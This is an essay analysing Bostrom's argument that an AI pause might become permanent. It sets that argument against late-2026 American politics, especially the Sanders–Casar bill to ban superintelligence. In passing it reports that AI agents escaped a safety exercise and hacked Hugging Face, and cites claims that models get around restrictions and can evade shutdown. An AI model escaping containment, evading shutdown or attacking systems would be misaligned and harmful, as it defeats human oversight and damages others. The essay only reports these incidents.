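In a footnote, Bostrom describes two ways a pause could go on indefinitely. One is hyperbolic discounting, which means caring much more about what happens now than about what happens slightly later, while hardly distinguishing between two distant dates. His example is someone who decides to go swimming and then balks at the cold water. To explain this with a constant discount rate, he says, the rate would have to be around 50% a minute, and anyone who applied that rate to everything would see no point in waiting an hour for dinner.

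Suppose people dread a launch because it might kill them, and this dread counts as a cost of 10 on the day. The later benefits are worth 15, and people count anything in the future at half its value. A year ahead, they see a cost of 5 and a benefit of 7.5, so they schedule the launch. When the day comes, the cost is 10 and the benefit is still 7.5, so they put it off for a year. They can repeat this forever, sincerely intending each time to go ahead on the next date. People with a constant discount rate would not change their minds, because the cost and the benefit would grow in the same proportion as the date approached.

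Economists have often found this kind of procrastination in individuals, such as people who keep putting off saving for retirement. There is less evidence that governments do it with major decisions, but the history of the smallpox virus is similar to what Bostrom describes. After the disease was eradicated, laboratories in the United States and Russia kept the last official stocks. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization, set June 1999 as the date for destroying them. In 1999 it let the laboratories keep them until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it extended the permission without a deadline. The laboratories still have the virus.

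An international body can therefore postpone an irreversible act for decades by repeatedly extending the deadline. But steep discounting may not explain the delay, because the American and Russian governments wanted to keep the virus, and fear of bioterrorism after the 2001 anthrax attacks strengthened their case.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless procrastination over AI, since a developer that hesitated would expect a rival to go ahead. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. The agency that PauseAI wants would have much of that discretion. Endless procrastination is also most likely if there is a particular day to dread. Bostrom notes that superintelligence may instead arrive through a series of small advances, and people might find each of those easier to accept.

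### Deciders who can afford to wait

Bostrom's other mechanism can work even if everyone is consistent. Suppose the people with influence over the launch are never very old or very sick, so waiting for decades suits them. By the end of that time, other people with their own reasons for delay may have replaced them.

He does not work through an example, but his formulas can supply one. Suppose the chance that a launch kills everyone is 50%, nobody can reduce it, and people discount future years at 3% a year. Somebody who expects to live more than about 32 more years is then better off if nobody ever launches. Somebody who expects fewer is better off with a launch today. Imagine a council whose members join with 45 years left and serve for ten years:

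- The council that takes office in 2030 refuses to launch. Its members retire in 2040 with about 35 years left, still opposed.
- The council of 2040 also starts with 45 years left, and also refuses. By about 2043 the members of the first council have changed their minds, but they no longer have a vote.
- The council of 2050 refuses too, and a few years later the members of the second council regret that it did.

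Most members come to want a launch within a few years of leaving office, and it never happens. They would refuse to launch even if they could foresee this, because while in office they prefer no launch at all to an immediate one.

The example depends on the risk never falling. The table shows how long a council would wait if the risk did fall, again with a 3% discount rate and a starting risk of 50%.

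| How the risk changes | Wait if members always have 45 years left | Wait if members always have 8 years left |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 50% | Forever | None |
| It falls by 1% of its value each year | 37 years | None |
| It falls by 10% of its value each year | 12 years | 5 months |

In Bostrom's model, replacing one group of comfortable people with another makes a delay permanent only if safety research stalls or the newcomers have different objections. Bostrom allows for the second possibility when he remarks that a new group may have "its own reasons for delay." One generation might fear extinction, the next might fear for its jobs, and a third might have grown up without superintelligence and see no need for it.

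There is little sign that the people who now make decisions about AI act on how long they expect to live. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis are all between 40 and 50, so a long wait would suit them, yet they are competing to build AGI. Donald Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73, so the two leaders best placed to agree on a halt would be among the people who personally lost most from it. Bostrom acknowledges that glory, profit and influence might make some people want AGI sooner, and that an old person might prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild. The mechanism is logically sound, but nobody has shown that life expectancy has influenced a decision about technology.

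### Three ways to pause

Bostrom compares three ways a pause might happen. A leading developer could stop on its own and use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. A government could impose a moratorium, or many governments could agree on a prohibition.

| Form of pause | What ends it | How long it could last | Risk that it never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer spends its lead | A competitor catches up | A few months with the leads of early 2026, longer if the competitor also stops | Lowest |
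| A government moratorium | The government lifts it | As long as the government likes | Higher, especially after a mass campaign against AI |
| An international prohibition | Members agree to lift it, or somebody breaks it | Indefinitely, if enforcement is tight | Highest |

The developer's pause needs no regulator and ends on its own. If the case for more precautions were very strong, the competitor might agree to pause too, perhaps after some government nudging, but other developers would eventually also catch up. When Bostrom wrote the paper, he thought it was unclear who was ahead and that any lead was only a few months.

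That might still be worth having, since in his model the first four months of safety research after AGI arrives cut the risk by roughly a third. But the developer would need to keep its lead until AGI arrived.

A government moratorium can last much longer, and Bostrom sees a greater risk that it would stay in place too long. He does not discuss whether one country's moratorium could stop superintelligence everywhere. It probably could not, since companies in other countries would carry on, and their progress would put pressure on the government to lift the moratorium. A national moratorium could lead to a permanent ban if other countries copied it, or if the country that adopted it was so far ahead that nobody else could build superintelligence.

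Bostrom also warns that a government might exempt national security from its moratorium. An exemption would make a permanent ban less likely, because military laboratories would continue the work. But he expects it would also lead to more destructive uses of AI, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent safety research, and it might help somebody stage a coup.

### Bans that come from mass politics

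Bostrom thinks a moratorium is less likely to become permanent if it results from what he calls "technocratic pragmatics" than if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises the very idea of superintelligence. He makes this claim in one sentence and cites no cases.

Officials who ban something because of a specific hazard can lift the ban when the hazard is under control, and few people will notice. A politician who won an election by calling superintelligence evil would look like a traitor for lifting a ban on it. Earlier halts offer some support for this reasoning. American officials resumed funding for gain-of-function research after three years, while Germany, with its decades-old anti-nuclear movement, closed all its reactors.

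But mass movements also lose influence. A moral crusade wrote Prohibition into the American constitution, yet the ban lasted less than fourteen years. The parallel offers only limited comfort, because Americans knew what they were missing and many went on drinking, while nobody living under a ban on superintelligence would remember having it. Technical rules can also be hard to remove. Dean Ball argued that drug regulators still use outdated trial methods because the people who run the system have an interest in keeping it, and voters rarely care much about such things.

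Bostrom's claim is plausible, but a handful of cases cannot establish it. Geoffrey Miller thought that laws rarely work without a stigma behind them, and that ordinary people would report illegal AI research only if they found it disgusting. If he is right, a ban without stigma, which is the more reversible kind, would be harder to enforce.

### Nowhere left to continue

A strict international prohibition would avoid some of the dangers of a national one. If it covered all new frontier systems and inspectors could check compliance, no government could secretly build a military AI under an exemption. But Bostrom thinks this kind of ban is also the most likely to become permanent, since "there would be no place where AI development could continue". He adds that the enforcement system might eventually lead to a kind of global totalitarianism. If enforcement were loose, development would continue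 in the least cooperative countries and in the secret programmes of members who cheated.

Suppose that under loose enforcement there is a 5% chance each year that a cheat or an outsider builds superintelligence. The prohibition then has only about an 8% chance of lasting fifty years. If strict enforcement cuts the yearly chance to 0.1%, the prohibition has about a 95% chance of lasting that long. With loose enforcement, humanity will almost certainly get superintelligence from whoever was least willing to stop. If enforcement is strict, it will probably get superintelligence only if the authorities decide to allow it, and they might procrastinate as Bostrom describes.

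The percentages are invented, but the trade-off does not depend on them. Anything that makes a halt harder to break also removes a way for it to end by accident. Bostrom's claim about permanence is better supported here than elsewhere, because it follows from what strict enforcement means. He leaves open how strict the enforcement could become.

He suggests a more modest agreement for a case in which American and Chinese projects are level and about to build dangerous systems. Neither could risk stopping alone, but they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and use the time to work on critical safety problems. Inspectors could perhaps confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle, which is much easier than searching the world for secret research.

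### Making a halt easier to end

The fixed period in that suggestion is the closest Bostrom comes to proposing a sunset clause, which makes a rule lapse unless somebody renews it. Such a clause helps against procrastination because the pause ends if nobody acts. Developers are then free to resume, though not required to, and no official has to choose the day.

Sunset clauses can end even popular bans. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles, which it called assault weapons, for ten years. The ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, although polls showed most Americans supported it. But renewal can become routine, as it has with Congress's restriction on editing human embryos.

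Whether a temporary pause lasts depends heavily on whether the parties must agree to renew it or to end it. Suppose that two powers review a pause every year, and that each is equally likely to want to continue or to resume, independently of the other. If the pause continues only when both want to continue, it has about a 0.1% chance of surviving five reviews. If it ends only when both want to resume, the chance is about 24%. Bostrom does not discuss renewal.

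Neither Bostrom nor the critics who answered him in detail propose scheduled votes. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper came close, wanting a quick ban on AGI, perhaps forever, while humans made themselves more capable, but thinking it should "remain possible to collectively reevaluate this later". A vote on a set date would ensure that people reconsidered the ban. It would also give the old and the sick a say, which a council of comfortable people would not. But voters could choose to extend the ban each time.

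Bostrom says that a rule allowing AGI once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that in practice it could be hard to write the criteria precisely enough. If they could be written, a later council would find it harder to replace the original reason for delay with a new one. Häggström instead demands majority consent, which would respect people's wishes better than a safety test but would not oblige anyone to ask people what they want.

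Allowing research to continue may matter most, because a council like the one in the example waits forever only if the risk stops falling. A ban that also stopped safety research could create the stalemate that keeps the ban in place. Bostrom does not propose exempting research from a ban, though the pause he prefers, after AGI arrives, would let researchers keep working.

### A reader's answers

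On LessWrong, one reader called this part of Bostrom's paper "mostly just strawmen" and answered twelve of his fourteen points.

| Bostrom's worry | The reader's answer |
|---|---|
| A pause comes too early, so people refuse a later one | Perhaps true of 2023, but unlikely in 2026 |
| Rules become box-ticking, work moves underground or to the military, or treaty members cheat | These are failed pauses, and they do not show that speeding up is safer |
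| Recession and pessimism make people fight over resources | The world economy is far from dependent on near-AGI systems and prospered before AI |
| The world stays exposed to dangers that better AI could reduce | Nobody knows how to control such an AI, so expecting it to help is blind faith |
| Enforcement leads towards totalitarianism | Governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without it, and large data centres are no harder to control at present |
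| Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends | A successful pause would stop that progress and make it taboo |
| People cannot learn to live with weaker AI first | They are already doing so, and those systems would remain |
| Attitudes to AI become polarised | Bostrom's paper is not helping |
| AI companies close ranks and push safety researchers aside | They already do, and pause advocates are not to blame |
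| A short pause becomes permanent | No realistic global pause would have a fixed length, and it would end when the world agreed to end it |

The reader did not answer two of Bostrom's worries. One was that warnings will lose credibility if nobody heeds them and no catastrophe follows. The other was that calls for a pause might draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify competition between countries.

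Some of the reader's answers are good. Bostrom lists fourteen harms that a pause might do, but has no matching list of ways in which going ahead might backfire, and he gives only a couple of sentences to the benefits of campaigning for a pause, such as more money for safety research. But the reader dismisses several worries by counting only successful pauses as pauses. People deciding whether to campaign can't do this, because they don't know whether the pause they get will be a successful one. The answer about recession is also too quick. By early 2026 companies that make or use AI chips accounted for a large share of the American stock market, so a sudden halt could do a lot of damage even though the economy once managed without them.

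Two of the reader's answers are hard to reconcile. The reader says a pause would not need a police state because governments would only have to control large data centres, but also says a successful pause would stop progress in algorithms. Governments can find a data centre from its size and electricity use, whereas a few people with ordinary computers can work on algorithms. The reader would rely on a taboo to stop them. That taboo would probably also deter some of the research needed to show that AI was safe, and Bostrom thinks stigma is what makes a ban likely to last.

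The reader accepts that the pause would have no end date. It would end with a global consensus that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. Greg Colbourn made much the same demand in 2023, but without the second option. People could choose to end the pause because they were dying of old age, even if safety research had stalled, much as Bostrom's heart patient chooses surgery.

The word "consensus" is ambiguous. It need not mean unanimity, which Häggström conceded would amount to a ban, but the reader doesn't say how many people or governments could block it. The reader also predicts that a pause would end in this way, but offers no more evidence for this than Bostrom does for his own prediction.

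This dispute rests on a disagreement about what would count as failure. If the world never agreed to build superintelligence, Bostrom would say that a temporary measure had become a disaster, while the reader could say that humanity had considered the gamble and declined it. Evidence about how long bans last cannot settle that disagreement. It would help to know why people were still refusing, because a public that had rejected superintelligence after looking at good evidence is in a different position from a council that kept postponing the decision.

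Bostrom did not reply to these answers in the discussion. He responded to another reader, who thought humanity would probably build superintelligence eventually. The reader expected people to rebuild after a catastrophe and a totalitarian government without superintelligence to collapse before very long, but was not confident of either. The reader also thought that launching a dangerous AI would be inconsiderate towards any other civilisations in the universe. Bostrom replied that those civilisations might also care whether humanity ever produced a superintelligence, which would be a reason for speed. He called his views on this "quite tentative" and did not explain why a ban would outlast the governments that enforced it.

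## Late 2026: the worry set against a real backlash

In November 2023, Nick Bostrom said that if attitudes to AI moved as far in each of the next three years as they had in the past one, the result would be more or less a permanent ban. Those three years ended in November 2026, when American voters restricted data centres in dozens of places and the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. On 2 December Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Only the president can formally declare one, as Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, so the speech had no legal effect. Sanders already had a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and he planned to reintroduce it when the new Congress met in January.

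Most people who worried about a permanent ban feared that a temporary halt would never be lifted, but Sanders wants his ban on superintelligence to be permanent from the start.

### Votes against data centres

Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reported that voters had helped to pass 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cited a lower count from the technology site Tom's Hardware, which found about 45 measures on the ballot and about 33 restrictive ones that passed. The two counts may differ over what makes a measure restrictive.

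Sanders called the result "an unmistakable message" to Congress. Landes thought voters had mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. He argued that a town that turns away a data centre is deciding on permits and costs, and that its decision should not be treated as support for banning superintelligence.

If Landes is right, AI companies could satisfy many of these voters without changing their research, by paying for power lines, building their own power stations or moving to less populated areas. The White House had already obtained voluntary promises from companies about power supply, infrastructure costs and investment in local communities. One of Geoffrey Miller's readers had predicted in 2023 that public anger would be misdirected, and the data-centre votes fit that prediction fairly well.

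Local restrictions could still slow AI if enough places adopted them. Scott Alexander had suggested that a halt might come about as California's housing shortage did, through rules that made building slow and annoying. Matthew Barnett answered that people could build in Texas instead, and an AI company can likewise move a data centre to another state or country. Restrictions would therefore have to spread very widely to stop frontier training, and by December 2026 many were temporary pauses that local governments had adopted to study the effects.

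Sanders had tried to do the same thing nationally. In March he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. This would give companies a reason to support a safety law, because they couldn't build without one. But anyone who wanted the moratorium to continue would only have to block every safety law. Congress often fails to agree on such laws, so the moratorium could last a long time even if most members wanted it to end.

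The issue also brought together people who agree on little else. Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, both opposed data centres, according to Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). An alliance like this makes restrictions easier to pass, but its members may not agree on when to remove them.

### What the polls measure

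Giella reported a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, and nearly half of all Americans were strongly opposed. She also reported a Politico poll in which about two in three said there was at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Sanders told the Senate that 81% of Americans thought Congress was not doing enough to regulate AI, as Hindustan Times reported in *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*.

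| Year | What Americans told pollsters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI threatens humanity's future | 61% |
| 2023 | Regulators should actively try to prevent superintelligence | 63% |
| 2025 | They do not want a race to superintelligence | 95% |
| 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two in three |
| 2026 | They oppose AI data centres in their area | 70% |
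| 2026 | Congress is not doing enough to regulate AI | 81% |

The first and fourth rows come closest to measuring the same thing. If they are comparable, worry about humanity's future rose by about six percentage points in three years. But the pollsters asked different questions, and the later figure is hard to interpret because one person might call a 1% risk "moderate" and another might use the word for a 30% risk. Fear of AI was already common in 2023, which leaves less room for it to spread.

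None of these answers amounts to support for a permanent ban. Someone who only wants a law against deepfakes could agree that Congress is doing too little. Someone who thinks AI is quite likely to destroy humanity might still want it built in twenty years, after more safety research. The 2023 question about preventing superintelligence comes closest, but it doesn't specify whether regulators should prevent it for a decade or forever.

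People may also have come to care more about AI without changing their opinion of it. That would give politicians more reason to act even if poll numbers had hardly moved. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that Sanders said that during the midterm campaign, voters in every part of the country had responded well to policies opposing the advance of AI. But Sanders is hardly a neutral judge, and if Landes is right about people's motives, the data-centre votes are poor evidence that people care more about AI.

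### A ban and a pause in the same bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Two months earlier, more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited the attack. Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar did so in the House the next day.

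The bill combines measures that would end in different ways.

| Measure | What it covers | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity | A new Act of Congress |
| Ban on dangerous abilities | Systems that can, for example, evade shutdown, launch unauthorised cyberattacks, help design weapons of mass destruction or improve themselves | For one system, removing the ability. For the rule, a new Act |
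| Pause on advanced AI | Systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | A new federal department is fully staffed and has made the required safety rules |
| Approval of advanced AI | Advanced systems, once the pause is over | For one system, the department's approval. For the rule, a new Act |

A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a secretary in the president's cabinet, would run all this. It could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or make them unusable, according to Tom's Guide in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. People who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to twenty years. A company could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", which the Hong Kong news site HK01 described in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI* as loss of the right to operate, forced dissolution and seizure of assets. Employees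 who had not made the decisions could face a ten-year ban from the industry.

The bill would also forbid people to own or fund superintelligence, HK01 reported. Miller had expected stigma to drive away researchers and investors first, and laws to come later. Sanders and Casar would use the law to do much of this directly.

### How the pause would end

Barnett expected a pause to continue mainly because nobody can prove an AI system safe. Sanders and Casar avoid this problem at first, because their pause would end without such a proof once the department had its staff and rules. Congress would not have to vote again. Checking whether the rules exist is much easier than judging whether researchers have solved alignment.

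Staffing is a less reliable condition. According to *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the House bill's pause would last until the department was "fully staffed". Government departments nearly always have vacancies, so officials or judges would have to decide what the phrase meant. A president could also prolong the pause by not nominating a secretary, the Senate by not confirming one, or Congress by not funding the department.

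Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013 because Republican senators wanted to change how the bureau worked. The delay limited the new regulator, and the companies it was meant to supervise did not object. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a similar delay could instead prolong the pause on AI. Politicians who wanted AI to advance would have to build up the department quickly, while those who wanted to keep the pause could leave posts empty.

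Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune advanced systems during the pause, according to The Standard. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, and researchers use it to correct a model's behaviour as well as to make it more capable. The pause would therefore hold up some safety research unless the department or Congress made an exception. This would matter little over a year, but in Bostrom's model the benefit of waiting comes entirely from safety research, so a long pause of this kind could pass without making AI much safer.

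The problem of proof would return after the pause, because advanced systems would need federal approval before companies could deploy them. Tom's Guide reported that companies would also need permission to develop them. If the department demanded near-certainty, it might never approve anything, and the pause would in effect continue. David Manheim proposed a similar arrangement in 2023, and Barnett thought it might have the same effect as a ban. If the department instead accepted the kind of evidence regulators accept for medicines, it would approve some systems and refuse others.

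Each year, the secretary would also adjust the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. PauseAI had suggested the same figure in 2024, and Stop AI had wanted to start there before cutting the limit much further. If the computing needed for dangerous AI falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, as Thomas Larsen assumes, the secretary would have to lower the threshold to about 10²³ after five years. Another secretary could instead raise it and free most companies from the rules, which fits Bostrom's view that officials could end a technical restriction more easily than politicians could end a moral one.

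### How the ban could end

Landes noted that Congress would have to pass another law to end the ban on superintelligence, since no official could lift it. This would normally need a majority in the House, sixty votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. So 41 senators could keep the ban even if most of the country wanted it gone.

It is hard to say how long such a law would last, but its survival would depend heavily on politics. If, for illustration, each two-year Congress had a 5% chance of repealing the ban, the ban would have about a 28% chance of surviving fifty years. The chance of survival would be about 78% if the chance of repeal were 1%, and less than 0.5% if it were 20%.

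American cannabis law, one of Miller's examples, suggests that repeal can take a long time. Federal law still prohibits recreational use, more than a decade after polls began to show that most Americans wanted it legalised. People can ignore much of that law because states stopped enforcing their own bans and federal prosecutors mostly left users alone. An AI company planning to spend billions of dollars could not rely on prosecutors to leave it alone.

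Still, Congress could repeal this ban far more easily than governments could amend the treaty that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares drafted, because any single country could block an amendment. Sanders and Casar would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Such agreements would make the ban harder to undo, because the United States would have to leave or renegotiate them as well as repeal its own law.

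Solving alignment would not lift the ban in either the treaty or the bill. The bill covers any AI that exceeds human performance in most domains, or that is able to destroy or disempower humanity, regardless of what it would choose to do. Even a system that everybody trusted would be illegal. This goes further than the safety promises that the sponsors say they are enforcing. Sanders's office noted that Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop development if their technology became too dangerous and they lacked safeguards. Those promises would let the companies resume once they had safeguards, but the bill has no such provision for superintelligence.

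Congress could fix this without weakening the ban in the meantime. It could add a sunset clause of, say, fifteen years, or let the department recommend ending the ban, with a guaranteed vote in Congress on the recommendation.

### How much AI the ban would reach

The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. This version would have banned AGI as well. The 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains.

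Even the narrower version would cover an AI slightly better than people in most domains, which is less than most people in this debate mean by superintelligence. Bostrom's preferred plan is to reach AGI, study it for months or years, and then decide when to go further. The bill would leave researchers very little room to do this, because it could cover AGI after a small improvement.

The ban on dangerous abilities could reach even further. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that AI already in use has, by the sponsors' own account, the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' release supports part of this. In it, Sanders and Casar wrote that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI, which is close to several of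 the abilities the bill would prohibit.

Some current chatbots might stay legal. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might be able to fix a system and keep it. But nobody knows how to remove some of these abilities without also removing useful ones. A model that can find security flaws to repair them can also find them for an attack, and a model that helps biologists understand viruses may help somebody make one. How much AI people lost would depend heavily on whether the department wanted companies to remove an ability or to make it hard to misuse.

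This makes the bill both more threatening and less likely to last. A ban on a technology nobody had used would have few opponents, as happened with human cloning. If a ban took away tools that millions of people used at work, they would probably demand changes. Alexander had expected ordinary voters to turn against an AI ban when it affected their laptops.

In the summer of 2026 Sanders also suggested paying Americans $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies, Gioino reported. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982, and politicians there have found it very hard to cut. Voters who received AI money might likewise resist rules that threatened their payments.

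### The reasons for a permanent ban

In his speech, Sanders acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced and that AI might turn out well for humanity. "I would rather be safe than sorry," he said, Giella reported. This is a good reason to pause if pausing does little harm. Bostrom would answer that never building superintelligence is not safe, because old age kills everyone now alive and other disasters might destroy civilisation.

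The disagreement depends on how bad it would be never to build superintelligence, compared with human extinction. Sanders quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI would cause extinction within a few decades. If the only choices were to accept that risk or never build superintelligence, never building it would be better only for someone who considers that outcome less than 10% to 20% as bad as extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz's answers in 2023 implied a figure somewhere above 2% and far below 50%, so he could favor either choice. By Bostrom's 2026 count of expected years of life, never building it is 97% as bad as extinction, so the risk is well worth taking.

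Hinton's figure supports a temporary pause much better than a permanent ban, because waiting is also an option. For people who think never building advanced AI is as bad as extinction, a law that halved a 20% risk of extinction would be worth passing only if it had at least an 89% chance of eventual repeal, whether or not its sponsors called it permanent.

Sanders also gave reasons that do not depend on the size of the risk. He wrote that human beings must keep control of the planet. This could mean that people should not build a system they cannot control, in which case researchers might one day remove his objection by learning to control it. It could also mean that nothing should ever be more intelligent than people, an objection that no research could remove. In his September announcement he spoke of banning systems "that humanity cannot fully control", which suggests the first meaning,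 but the permanent ban fits the second better.

Some of the bill's supporters at AI companies seemed to have a temporary ban in mind. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). He thought current development would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't play such games. Someone who believes it could go extremely right has a reason to want the ban reconsidered once the odds improve.

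People with that view may reasonably support a permanent ban if it is the only strong measure available and they expect Congress to repeal it when the danger has passed. Barnett told Zach Stein-Perlman in 2023 to be suspicious of arguments for advocating something one thinks is bad. His warning applies here in a milder form, because these supporters would be relying on a future Congress to correct a law whose wording goes further than their reasons justify.

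Sanders also fears for jobs, privacy, children and democracy. In October 2025 his office warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. Successful safety research would not prevent such losses, and superintelligence that worked perfectly might increase them. So even if the experts he quotes changed their minds, he and many of his voters would still have reasons to oppose repeal.

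### What AI company leaders asked for

By late 2026, leaders of the companies building advanced AI were also asking for limits, but ones that would let development continue. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, he proposed a deal between the United States and China that would ban certain dangerous uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons, and require tests before release. The deal would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.

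Under Amodei's proposal, the two countries could also jointly pause all AI development if the risks became too high. Sanders, by contrast, would begin with a pause. Amodei's version resembles Bostrom's idea that American and Chinese projects on the brink of something dangerous could stop for a fixed period. Such a pause would be much more likely to become permanent if the two governments had to agree to end it than if they had to agree to renew it.

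The Institute for Law & AI saw a tension in Amodei's plan, because he also wanted to hold back Chinese AI through export controls on chips, tighter security at American laboratories and measures against copying American models. A government has less reason to trust an agreement with a country that is putting this kind of pressure on it. The full title of the institute's article suggests it was interested in trading some of these restrictions for a Chinese promise to slow down. If neither side would trade, a joint pause would be hard to start, and the question of how to end it would not arise.

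On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of its training, by at least six weeks. The company would also wait fourteen days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors, Phillips reported. Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself, and others in the industry immediately criticized the proposal. Common Dreams, in *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), described the delay as "halting development" of Anthropic's most advanced models. That wording makes a short delay sound like the kind of halt Sanders wanted.

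A six-week delay is about the least likely kind of pause to become permanent. No law requires it, and Anthropic's competitors could overtake the company if it lasted much longer. For the same reason, it can't provide decades of safety research. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and in February Amodei said much the same about slowing down. Sanders's office collected both remarks in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Conditional promises like these don't commit anyone until governments arrange an agreement.

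On the same day as Amodei, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Their proposal assumes that somebody will build superintelligence. It also includes something like an exit condition at every threshold, though Barnett's question about what would count as a demonstration applies to each one.

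Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, doubted that people could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they were, according to Giella. That doubt is a reason to limit AI's capabilities, but it leaves room for systems somewhat more capable than people. Sanders and Casar would set their permanent limit at roughly human level. Altman and Wang would set a higher limit, and Altman's would change over time.

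Pause advocates have reason to distrust the AI companies' calls for regulation. A company that accepts limits in principle may still oppose each particular limit, and Sanders thinks the companies have not acted on their earlier promises. But the calls matter for Bostrom's worry because they come from the people with the most money at stake. If Congress adopted rules with thresholds that change over time, it might satisfy enough worried voters to make a permanent ban less likely.

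### Why a ban was still remote in December

The Senate sent its version of the bill to the Commerce Committee and the House sent its version to the Oversight Committee, but neither committee had approved it by early December. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona who helped introduce the House bill, wants the pause and the ban at the top of her party's agenda from the first day.

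A Democratic majority improves the bill's chances of getting a vote. Sanders is due to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, where he can hold hearings on AI, but the Commerce Committee handled his bill in 2026. He will also need more support among Democrats. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, announced a plan in September to regulate AI, which is a much more modest aim than a permanent ban.

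Donald Trump is the larger obstacle. In a September address to the UN General Assembly, he refused to stifle AI and said, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, and no party has held that many seats in both since the 1960s. Unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans join the Democrats, the bill cannot become law before his term ends in January 2029.

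Common Dreams reported that Trump did not seem to know that superintelligence has a specific meaning. He wanted government documents to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. The change could confuse the argument about a ban, since some voters may now take "superintelligence" to mean ordinary AI. They might then support or oppose Sanders's ban based on whether they like their chatbots.

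His administration has also ruled out milder measures. The Standard reported that Executive Order 14409 rejects mandatory licensing of new models before release, while the Sanders–Casar bill depends on a licensing system once its pause ends. Other governments were not preparing a licensing system either. The financial news site Forkast reported that all members of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, endorsed principles at the start of September that advise against creating new regulators just for AI. Sanders and Casar announced their bill, which would create a new department, the day after the G20 meeting ended.

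Companies also kept building AI models. On 1 December, the day before Sanders spoke, Jeff Bezos announced Ergo, an Amazon model that anyone can download and modify. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, which is above the limit PauseAI's 2024 proposal would have set for training.

### Bostrom's three years

Attitudes did not simply keep moving at the pace of 2023, and Bostrom had not predicted that they would. One of his examples of changing attitudes among policymakers was the White House executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The federal government in December 2026 was more openly in favour of rapid AI development than the one Bostrom had in mind.

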